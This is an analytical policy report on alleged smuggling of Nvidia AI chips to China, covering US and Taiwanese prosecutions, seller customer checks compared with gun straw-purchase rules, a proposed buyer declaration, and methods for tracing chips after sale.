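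Two days later, an undercover agent watched two of these engineers cover Nvidia's labels with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand agents could find no trace of. One engineer said in Mandarin that this was for "export purposes" and that they should not discuss the problems. O'Neill alleges that Gong, who owned a technology company in Brooklyn, hired the engineers and used a group chat to send them to warehouses.

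The export filings were false as well. A New York shipping company had been declaring that the shipments contained "adapters", needed no licence and were going to an air freight facility near Toronto. The filings named a Colorado company as the American party to the export. Agents who went to its address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. Existing law clearly covers the lies in these filings because they were submitted to the government.

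Agents removed more than $30 million of chips and servers, including 91 circuit boards that each hold eight H200s. The people waiting for the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered $1 million for their return if inspectors could check them first. Six inspectors arrived on 27 May, at least four of whom worked for an IT company in Virginia that Yuan ran for its Beijing parent. Undercover agents watched them open the boxes and count the contents. The $1 million went to a Houston bank account that the government had set up, and BIS detained the chips the next day.

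Fox alleges that Yuan organised the inspectors and agreed to stop them from mentioning China. Yuan then allegedly joined discussions about what to tell BIS. One plan was to present his company as the customer, with new contracts and invoices to support the story. A planning document described another company in the proposed chain as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS". Yuan pointed out that the dates on some of the papers would be wrong.

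The group was looking for a straw purchaser after the purchase. A signed declaration like Form 4473 would have made that harder, because the seller would already have had a dated record of the buyer and the chips' intended destination.

### What the helpers knew

Fox says Yuan joined the conspiracy on about 21 May, more than a week after agents had taken the chips, and does not accuse him of buying them. The evidence tying Yuan to chips that were actually shipped concerns a separate batch of 85 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, worth about $663,000 in total. His company stored them in its Virginia office.

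An employee there was cooperating with agents and sent them photographs. A contact at a Shenzhen company told the employee to replace the Nvidia labels with false ones. The employee removed the Nvidia labels but understood that Yuan did not want the false ones because they would look suspicious. Agents followed the chips to another warehouse in New Jersey, where the papers listed a company in Germany as the destination. After the agents visited, the destination changed to Taiwan, and BIS stopped the shipment.

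The messages may also help Yuan's defense. When a colleague suggested what an inspector should tell the authorities, Yuan asked how the Hong Kong firm was connected to the goods and said the answer should be "based on the facts".

One engineer's account shows why the mental state in the offence matters. He told agents that Gong never explained the relabelling, but that he suspected "it was not a good thing". He knew the goods were Nvidia products and had seen online videos saying such products could not go to China. If the offence required only reasonable cause to believe, as the gun offences do, someone like him would be fairly easy to charge. Agents arrested him for entering the country illegally, and O'Neill relies on him as a source against Gong.

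### The Houston trial

Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Yuan faces up to 20 years for conspiring to violate the export-control statute, and Gong faces up to 10 years for conspiring to smuggle. Their trial was due to start on 15 June 2026.

Lawyers for one defendant argued that records of President Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client innocent, since Trump had announced licensed H200 sales to China hours after the charges became public. In early June, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House communications. He had indicated that a refusal would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged and the H200 sales were still unlicensed at the time of the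 alleged scheme.

The prosecutors seem to be right about the law. A decision to approve some exports in 2026 does not authorise unlicensed exports made in 2025, and Fox found no sign that anyone in the network had applied for a licence. The announcement may matter more to a jury, which could wonder why it should convict two men over a chip that the government now allows some Chinese companies to buy. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the president's remarks had not changed the rules at the time.

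Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that Hoyt withdrew the demand on 15 June. But he also postponed the trial without setting a new date.

A court excluded key evidence in one of the American chip cases, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published on 1 December 2026. The article does not name the case or give the court's reasons. The ruling cannot be Hoyt's order about the White House, which concerned what prosecutors had to give the defence, not what a jury could hear, but it could be a later ruling in the same case. The missing details matter because these prosecutions depend heavily on private messages, and excluding them could leave little evidence of what a buyer knew.

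### Two orders that failed

In the Atlanta case, the sellers' own checks stopped the alleged scheme before any chips moved. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three defendants: Tommy Shad English of Atlanta, Matthew Kelly of New York and Stanley Yi Zheng. In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, about 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. The group allegedly used false end-user certificates, which are signed statements of who will use the goods, to make the customer appear to be in Thailand.

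The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China. According to the Justice Department, the seller also thought it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails. The chip maker then tried to verify the customer in Thailand and could not. The sale fell through, as did a later order for 500 servers.

The defendants were unusually direct in their messages about what they knew. In March 2024, Kelly allegedly drafted a pitch asking for people who could find Chinese buyers or a company to act as a front. Zheng replied within half an hour, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." He added that mentioning it would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. If the messages are genuine, Zheng would have difficulty arguing that he thought the exports were legal.

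Investigators got messages like these from Kelly's phone, which border officers took at Newark airport on 13 February 2026, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. That was two years after the chip maker had failed to verify the Thai customer. Refusing a suspicious order kept the chips out of China, but the three men could apparently still try other sellers in the meantime.

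Zheng was arrested on 22 March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later. They may not have been indicted by then, despite CRN's headline. Gerut wrote in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges. The failure of both orders would not rule out a conviction, because the main export statute, unlike § 932, covers attempts.

### Paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore

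Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on a three-count indictment that includes conspiracy to violate the export rules. The Justice Department alleges that he smuggled servers worth more than $300 million to China, using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, identifies the countries as Malaysia and Singapore.

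EconoTimes reports that in a Los Angeles case, which appears to be Lui's, the papers looked valid when the servers left the United States because, prosecutors say, neither country required a licence then. The alleged lie was therefore about the servers' final destination. Under BIS's November rule, the same shipments would now need a licence unless the customer was American.

An FBI official said in the announcement that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. In its summary, the department says only that the servers went to China. The difference matters for judging the harm, but an unlicensed export to a private Chinese company would be just as illegal.

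The announcement includes thanks to private companies for their help, but no account of what exposed the shipments or what Lui told his suppliers. If he told them that the servers were for customers in Malaysia or Singapore, he was a straw purchaser in the ordinary sense, though any suppliers who knew otherwise would be his accomplices.

Prosecutors in Los Angeles had brought a smaller case in August 2025, charging Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang under the main export statute with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

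### A realtor that sold no houses

In the Tampa case, the nominal buyer was Janford Realtor, a company owned by two of the defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li. It had never taken part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). An estate agent has no obvious use for AI chips, so any seller who looked into the company should have questioned the sale.

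But prosecutors allege that the chip supplier, Brian Raymond, was part of the scheme. Raymond ran an electronics company in Alabama and allegedly provided Nvidia chips to Ho and others knowing that they were for illegal export. If so, the front company did not need to fool him. It may still have helped deceive others, such as officials, banks and Raymond's own suppliers. Prosecutors also allege fake contracts, false paperwork and lies about where the chips were going.

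The indictment covers four exports through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The department has not said publicly how agents learned of the plans.

The defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China, a small sum for this trade. The A100s in Yuan's office were worth about $7,800 each, and at that price 400 would cost roughly $3.1 million.

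Prosecutors charged Ho, Li, Raymond and a fourth defendant, Jing Chen, with conspiracy, export violations, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. Ho and Raymond also face separate money-laundering counts. The government wants to keep the 50 H200s. In December 2026, EconoTimes still described the facts as allegations. It also mentioned guilty pleas and judgments among the five American cases but did not list everyone they apply to.

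### Insiders at Super Micro

The largest case involves executives of the seller, Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026) alleges that the two worked with Sun, an outside broker, to supply customers in China.

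The buyer on paper was a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly told its executives what to order. Super Micro shipped the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly prepared false records showing that Company-1 would use the servers itself, so that Super Micro would approve the sales.

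The lie was therefore aimed at the seller, as in a straw purchase, but some of the people behind it were the seller's own employees. The equivalent at a gun shop would be a sales manager who recruited the customer, helped fill in the form and passed it to an honest colleague for approval.

Company-1 allegedly bought and diverted at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). That is about as much as the Houston and Los Angeles totals combined. News reports often describe this as a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of technology, but that figure is the value of the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said how much of that total reached China.

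In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December 2025 the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection. A surveillance camera recorded Sun and others preparing replicas for it, including by switching serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. Prosecutors have not said publicly what first made them suspicious of Company-1.

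Sun has since pleaded guilty to the March indictment's three charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States, and to a fourth count of conspiring to obstruct justice. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that he entered the plea on 8 October, and AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) cites a court filing from 9 October. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, perhaps because the parties signed or filed a final version then.

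Sun must give information and testify if prosecutors ask him to. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Sun's sentencing is set for 8 September, probably so that he can testify first, as courts often arrange for cooperating witnesses. His plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw knew and did. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

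### The Keelung indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The defendants include Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, whom prosecutors described as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports.

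EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. At eight chips each, that would be 592 B300s. The number is small compared with the Super Micro case, but the chips are much better, and BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence for them. Neither publication says who posed as the buyer, what exposed the scheme or what happened to the other 56 servers.

Taiwan can prosecute people whom American prosecutors cannot easily bring to court. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so someone in Chang's position may be safe from an American trial as long as he stays there. Staying in Taiwan does not protect the Keelung defendants, because they are charged under Taiwanese law.

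### Which cases resemble gun straw purchases

The table groups the cases by who on the selling side knew the truth. The facts are allegations unless the last column mentions a plea.

| Kind | Case | Buyer on paper | What exposed it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True straw purchase | Houston | Hao Global and others | A tip about a warehouse, an undercover agent and a cooperating employee | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty, with no trial date reported |
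| True straw purchase (attempted) | Atlanta | A Thai company | Checks by the seller and chip maker, then a phone search | Three people charged |
| Probably a true straw purchase | Los Angeles (Lui) | Earthmade Computer | Not public | Lui indicted |
| Complicit seller | Tampa | Janford Realtor | Not public | Four people indicted; no plea reported by name |
| Corrupt insiders | Super Micro | "Company-1" in Southeast Asia | Not public, though cameras recorded the replicas | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
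| Corrupt insiders | Keelung | Not public | Not public | Nine people indicted |

The gun offences most resemble the first kind of case, in which a buyer with a clean record deceives an honest seller. A chip version of § 932 would also cover the Tampa purchases, because that section doesn't require deception. A chip version of the buyer's declaration would have helped most in the Houston and Atlanta cases, where an honest seller could have compared the buyer's answers with what it knew.

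Corrupt dealers are rare in ATF's recent gun trafficking investigations, but prosecutors have accused people on the selling side in three of the six chip cases. Six cases are too few to show how common this is, and prosecutors may prefer cases involving well-known companies. Still, a declaration would have done little good in the largest alleged scheme, because the executives who wanted the sale allegedly helped produce the false papers.

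## Checking the buyer before an AI chip is sold

When nobody on the selling side is in on the scheme, a chip seller, like a gun dealer, deals with the buyer and can still refuse to hand over the goods. Such a refusal seems to have stopped the alleged Atlanta scheme. But a licensed gun dealer has to check every buyer, while a chip seller mostly decides for itself how thoroughly to check.

### Red flags and the duty to ask

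BIS gives its general advice in *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, a supplement to the EAR. A seller should first check an order for red flags, which are circumstances suggesting diversion. If there are none, the seller can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate further. If there are any, the seller must ask about them and then reconsider the whole order. The sale can go ahead if there is a good explanation. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS and wait.

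Most of the red flags are common sense. The customer won't say what the goods are for, has little business background, or wants an expensive product without knowing how it performs. He offers cash where buyers normally need financing, or turns down the usual installation and training. The goods don't suit his line of business, or the final destination is a freight forwarder. Some of these signs are very close to what ATF tells gun shops to watch for.

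A few of these signs are weaker in the chip trade, because a data-centre company with its own engineers may not want the seller's installation service, and a reseller may routinely have goods sent to a forwarder. BIS therefore issued separate guidance on AI chips in May 2025. It advises sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated, whether its parent company is in China or another D:5 country, and whether the data centre has enough power and cooling to run the chips.

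The ban on self-blinding, or deliberately avoiding information, applies to all of these checks. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. One employee's knowledge can also count against the company.

However, BIS states that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". A reseller does not commit an offence just by failing to look for red flags. The failure matters if someone diverts the chips and BIS argues that the reseller must have known. By contrast, a gun dealer who skips a required background check breaks the law even if the customer turns out to be eligible. BIS could make chip sellers' checks compulsory too. It already requires chip factories to report quarterly on certain customers whose designs they manufacture.

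### Checking one order

According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters typically collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some also compare these with a business register. Avellar and Grunewald want a fuller check for high-risk orders. Their proposals and BIS's guidance suggest how a careful reseller would handle the order in the earlier example, where a Texas firm wants twenty B300 servers for a data centre outside Dallas. Suppose the firm is eight months old and the order is worth $10 million.

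The reseller would start by searching the Entity List and the government's other lists of restricted parties for the firm's registration number and the names of its directors and main shareholders. A new front company will pass this check easily because nobody has had time to list it.

The reseller next has to check who owns the Texas firm. If the owner is another company, the reseller has to ask who owns that company, and so on up to the ultimate parent. Commercial software can search corporate filings for links the customer left out, but it can't find a private agreement under which a friend holds the shares for someone else.

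The reseller would then ask how an eight-month-old company plans to use $10 million of servers. A firm that rents out computing power should have customers, or at least a plan for finding them. If it has two employees and a website with no prices, the reseller should ask for more information.

Checking the buyer's data centre is probably most useful, because a data centre is harder to fake than a document. A server with eight B300s draws about 14 kilowatts, so twenty of them need around 280 kilowatts before cooling, which an ordinary office can't supply. The reseller can ask for the lease and the electricity contract, then call the landlord on a number it found independently. This would have exposed the Texas firm, whose data centre does not exist. A better-funded smuggler could rent a real one. The buyer in the Super Micro case apparently had premises to fill with replicas.

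The reseller should also check where the payment comes from. If the $10 million comes from a Hong Kong company that appears nowhere in the paperwork, the reseller should stop the sale until it knows why. A smuggler can avoid this check by moving the money into the Texas firm's account first, so that only the bank sees where it came from. BIS already advises banks to review their customers and, where appropriate, their customers' customers for links to firms that have shipped certain sensitive goods to Russia. It could give banks similar advice about AI chips.

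The reseller should also ask who will collect the servers. If a freight forwarder plans to take them to a warehouse in New Jersey, that is hard to reconcile with a buyer's claim that they are for a data centre near Dallas. The reseller could insist on delivering them directly to the data centre.

The customer would sign a statement saying who will use the servers, where, and for what purpose. Avellar and Grunewald would also have the seller send BIS a form certifying that it had screened the customer, verified the owners, and resolved any red flags.

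### How much the checks can catch

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these enhanced checks as medium, meaning that they give real assurance but a sophisticated buyer can get around them. They consider the main weakness to be the screening software's data, which may be incomplete or out of date. The checks also end at the sale, so they can't detect what happens to the servers afterward.

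Avellar and Grunewald would reserve the fuller check for high-risk orders and suggest using BIS's red flags to identify them. But a well-prepared front company shows no red flags, so it would get only the ordinary check. It would be safer to run the fuller check on every new customer whose order exceeds a certain size. Buyers could split their orders to stay below the limit, as gun buyers can to avoid multiple-sale reports, but buying a large computing cluster a few servers at a time is inconvenient.

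They also give audits of sellers a medium rating. An independent auditor accredited by BIS would confirm that a seller had done its checks properly and had not deliberately avoided learning about its customers. BIS has no accreditation system yet. Because a seller might not report a customer that would draw scrutiny, a BIS computer system would compare sellers' reports with export licences and shipment records and flag large customers that no seller had reported. That comparison would work for exports but would probably miss domestic sales such as the Houston purchases.

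Audits are the nearest equivalent to ATF's inspections of gun dealers and have a similar limitation. An auditor can confirm that the seller asked for a lease and put it on file, but may not notice that the lease is fake. BIS could learn more by having undercover buyers place obviously suspicious orders with resellers, as in the stings on gun dealers.

Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to comparing an order with the customer's line of business, because even a moderately well-funded smuggler can set up or buy a company with a plausible reason to want chips. They recommend this check mainly for countries where diversion is unlikely, or in combination with other checks. The rating seems fair for a determined smuggler, but the check is cheap and some smugglers are careless, as the alleged use of an estate agency in the Tampa case suggests.

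The two authors acknowledge that all these ratings are their own judgements. Nobody seems to have tested customer checks on chip buyers the way Webster and colleagues tested the effect of stings on gun dealers.

### An actual-buyer form for chips

The alleged schemes in Atlanta and at Super Micro already included false statements about the end user, so a sworn declaration modelled on Form 4473 would help only if it did something that the documents in those cases did not.

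An end-use statement is largely a prediction, such as "we will install these servers in Dallas". If the servers end up in Shenzhen, the buyer can say that his plans changed. The questions on Form 4473 are instead about the moment of sale. A chip form could improve on the end-use statement with similar questions: "Has anyone else agreed to take these servers, or given you money to buy them? If so, who?"

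The Houston buyer in the earlier example has $10 million from a customer in China. He would have to name the customer or write "no". The reseller would refuse the order if he named the customer, and if he wrote "no", his bank records would show that he was lying. Prosecutors would not have to prove what he planned to do with the servers. This would work only if Congress or BIS had first closed the gap for lies told to private sellers.

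An honest reseller would answer "yes" and name its customer. That customer would then complete its own form, and so on until a company declared that it would use the servers itself. Investigators would have a signed answer from everyone in the chain, which they can't get now. Someone who found a Chinese customer only after buying the servers would have answered truthfully, so the form should also require the buyer to notify the seller before passing them on.

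None of this would stop a determined front company. Someone who already faces up to 20 years in prison for an illegal export won't worry much about a false form, and gun buyers regularly lie on Form 4473. The form would be more useful against people on the edges of a scheme, like the small-business owner in the earlier example, who might sign a vague purchase order without thinking but hesitate to lie in writing.

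A signed form could also make sellers less careful, because a reseller that has one may feel it has done its duty. The rules should state that a signature does not excuse ignoring a red flag. Prosecutors would also have to pursue buyers who lie on the form. If they brought charges as rarely as they do for lying on Form 4473, the chip form would soon become a formality.

The form still seems worth having, particularly for sales inside the United States, and it would cost an honest buyer only a few minutes.

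### Most flagged buyers would be honest

Even a good screen would flag more honest buyers than smugglers, because most buyers are honest. Suppose that 1,000 new customers order AI chips in a year and 50 of them are front companies. If the seller's screen flags 80 per cent of the fronts and 10 per cent of the honest buyers, it will flag 40 fronts and 95 honest buyers. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

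| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front companies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest buyers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged buyers, 40 (about 30 per cent) are fronts. That is six times the share among all new customers, so the flag is informative. But a seller that refused everyone it flagged would turn away 95 honest companies to stop 40 fronts.

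The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fronts are. If there were only 5 among the 1,000, the same screen would flag 4 of them and about 100 honest buyers, so fewer than one flag in twenty-five would be correct. Laqueur and colleagues' model had the same problem with California gun sales.

Sellers should therefore respond to a flag by asking questions, as BIS advises, rather than automatically refusing the sale. Suppose a fuller check on each of the 135 flagged buyers costs $5,000, clears 90 per cent of the honest ones and catches 80 per cent of the fronts. The seller would then refuse 32 fronts and 9 or 10 honest companies. The checks would cost $675,000 in total, which is not much when a single order may be worth $10 million.

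The burden of these checks would fall mainly on small resellers. Being new, having little trading history and buying for someone else all look suspicious, but they are also normal for an honest reseller that is just starting out. A two-week delay may be a nuisance for Dell, but a five-person reseller could lose its customer. Sellers could reduce the harm by telling flagged buyers which documents would clear them and by not repeating the full check for every order.

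The example also leaves out that a front company refused by one seller can try another. If each seller independently had an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, a front that approached five sellers would have about a two in three chance of getting past at least one. It could also learn from each refusal and prepare better papers for the next attempt. If sellers reported refused orders to BIS, BIS could warn the other sellers.

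### Screening by nationality

Export law does not require sellers to treat customers as suspects because they are Chinese or have Chinese names, though some sellers may be tempted to do this as a shortcut. A Chinese-born engineer who runs an American company in Ohio is an American customer under that law.

Screening for Chinese names would also work badly. Suppose that 30 of the 50 fronts in the example have a director with a Chinese name, and so do 200 of the 950 honest buyers. Flagging all 230 companies would catch fewer fronts than the original screen and flag more than twice as many honest companies, and only 13 per cent of the flags would be correct. Smugglers would soon lower that share by hiring people with other names to sign. The defendants in the Atlanta and Tampa cases include men named English, Kelly and Raymond, names that the screen would not flag.

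Questioning only the customers whose names sound foreign may be illegal. Federal civil rights law forbids businesses to refuse contracts because of race, and the Supreme Court has read that to cover ancestry. A seller can ask who owns a customer and where its money comes from, but it should ask every customer.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

A seller can legitimately check who owns a company, but it is less clear what the seller should do with the answer. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported on 25 November that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners. Faisal (2026) summarises the findings in *CBS Investigation*.

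One of the two is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later became a preferred partner with priority access to chips. This year it agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky.

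The other is Aivres, which has Nvidia's highest partner status. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. The United States blacklisted the parent in March 2023, but not Aivres. According to trade records analysed by the *New York Times*, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300.

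A whisky importer that wants 2,400 of Nvidia's best chips is an obvious case for a line-of-business check. Companies do change their business, so there may be a good explanation, but someone should have asked for it. RiCloud's age is a weaker warning sign, because a new subsidiary of an established company is less suspicious than a new company without an established parent.

But neither company looks like a straw purchaser merely because of its owners. RiCloud's parent is hardly concealed, since it is listed in Hong Kong. Selling chips to RiCloud for use in California is not an export, so Nvidia would not normally need a licence. If Yuxing had put the same subsidiary in Frankfurt, Nvidia would have needed a licence, which BIS would have presumptively denied. The suspended 50 per cent rule would not clearly close this gap, because it also concerns exports.

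CBS's findings therefore concern the law as well as Nvidia's diligence. A perfect ownership check would have identified both parent companies, but Nvidia could still lawfully have sold the chips unless it knew they were going somewhere they should not. According to Коммерсантъ's *CBS* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the findings, CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing, and US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation.

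### The dispute over Nvidia's own checks

Criticism of Nvidia's diligence grew during the autumn. On 2 October, Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had pointed to gaps in it. A larger scandal followed in November over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia's chips. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it smuggled some of them to China. News then emerged that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

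Huang briefly left his post before Nvidia reinstated him. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes BIS's November rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

Members of the House questioned Huang in private on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Lawmakers told ABC News that Huang had named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance (*Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter's response was that it "really wasn't him" (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say*, 2026). Meeks concluded that nobody was really in charge. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said Nvidia probably had controls suited to "a video game chip-making company".

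Mast also said that Teter gave detailed accounts of many customers and their ties to the Chinese government. If so, the company had collected much information about its buyers, and its weakness was in deciding who should act on it. Mast added that Teter had intervened in an investigation of Megaspeed without knowing about Huang's relationship. These are lawmakers' summaries of closed interviews and may be selective, although members of both parties gave similar accounts.

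Huang answered some of the criticism before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies can be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang accepted that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but said he thought this happened further down the supply chain. He believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting or would divert" them (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That does not quite answer the legal question, because under the EAR it is enough for a seller to be aware of a high probability of diversion.

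When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang replied that the people using them were not his customers and that knowing the end users was "a real problem". That is fair, but Nvidia has influence over the companies it supplies. Faisal reports that Nvidia told Dell and Super Micro to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries as the new licensing rules took effect. It could presumably also tell them to find out who owns their customers. Huang told another senator that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned of from recent news reports.

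Nvidia says it has complied with export law and has a team working to keep its products from bad actors. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department has subpoenaed Nvidia, but as a witness. On the public evidence, the critics have a good case that Nvidia's compliance was poorly organised, but a much weaker case that the company broke the law.

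Nvidia's reforms support the complaint about organisation. In mid-November it set up a board committee to oversee export controls. On 30 November it announced that it would appoint its first chief compliance officer, whose job would include export controls. It is considering external candidates.

Nvidia announced that its new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board. Bonifacic (2026) notes in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* that the officer was originally supposed to answer to a board committee. The original plan seems better, because a compliance officer sometimes has to stop a sale that the chief executive wants, and in this case the chief executive had a personal connection to the customer that caused the scandal.

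## Tracing AI chips after the sale

Police can trace a gun once they have recovered it. A smuggled AI chip usually ends up in a data centre that American officials never enter, so they rarely have a chip to trace. Tracing therefore has to work forwards from the sale, by checking that the chips are still where the buyer said they would be and investigating any that are missing.

Chips are easier than guns to check after a sale. Both have serial numbers, but a pistol is easy to hide, while a thousand B300 servers draw about 14 megawatts before cooling and need a large building. A chip can also respond to a signal over a network.

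Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking where chips are, and they think all six could be running within about a year. A "high" rating means even a well-resourced buyer with state backing would find the check hard to evade. A "low" rating means a moderately resourced smuggler could defeat it alone.

| Check | What the checker needs | What it can show | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping documents | Invoices, export filings, carrier and warehouse records | The route the chips took on paper | Low |
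| On-site inspection | Entry to the data centre and a list of serial numbers | Which chips are there that day | High |
| Fixed cameras | Cameras inside the data centre | Whether anyone has moved the equipment | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | Staff who carry a camera where an auditor directs | Roughly what a visitor would see | Medium |
| Return request | A register of chips and an office to receive them | Whether the owner can produce particular chips quickly | High |
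| Delay measurement | Working chips on a network and servers at known places | The greatest possible distance from a server | High |

### Paper records and a chip register

In a document check, BIS, the exporter or an auditor takes a random sample of chips and compares their licence, invoice and end-use statement with the export filing, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of what arrived. If an exporter declared 500 chips for a data centre in Penang and the warehouse there logged 300, someone has to explain the other 200. BIS already has the power to do these checks, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically it does so.

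Smugglers can forge documents, and a foreign reseller's records may be impossible to get. A sample of declared chip exports would also miss any chips that smugglers declared as something else, such as the "adapters" in the New Jersey case.

BIS has no central register of who owns which chip. Its licence files and export filings show how many chips a company has received in total, but not how many it still has, and the general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep an inventory. One precedent for requiring more is the Data Center Validated End User programme, under which foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

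Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to set up a registry of chip serial numbers and owners. If it also recorded each chip's location, BIS could notice when two companies claimed the same serial number, or when a company reported more chips than its building could power. Congress has ruled out a federal gun registry, but a chip registry raises no similar constitutional problem. The difficulty is getting foreign resellers to report when they sell chips to each other.

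Owners would also have to report chips they scrapped, and a smuggler could claim that missing chips had broken. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states should track chip inventories to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. It says technology alone won't solve open-ended problems such as verifying that owners have retired old chips.

A printed serial number is easy to remove, as the engineers in the New Jersey warehouse showed with Nvidia's labels. But an advanced AI chip also contains a unique secret key, which it can use to identify itself through a process called attestation. A checker sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key, proving its identity without revealing the key. Attestation works only when the chip has power, so it can't identify a chip in a crate.

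When agents seize chips, a register would let them trace the chips from the maker to the last declared owner, much as ATF traces a gun.

### Visiting the data centre

BIS can visit a buyer before approving a licence or after the chips arrive, which it calls an end-use check. If it cannot verify a foreign company, it can add the company to its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. Nvidia also checks customers' sites after shipment.

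Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company first send the inspectors its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping records. The inspectors would then count the chips, check a random sample of serial numbers, take photographs that record the time and place, and report any discrepancies to BIS.

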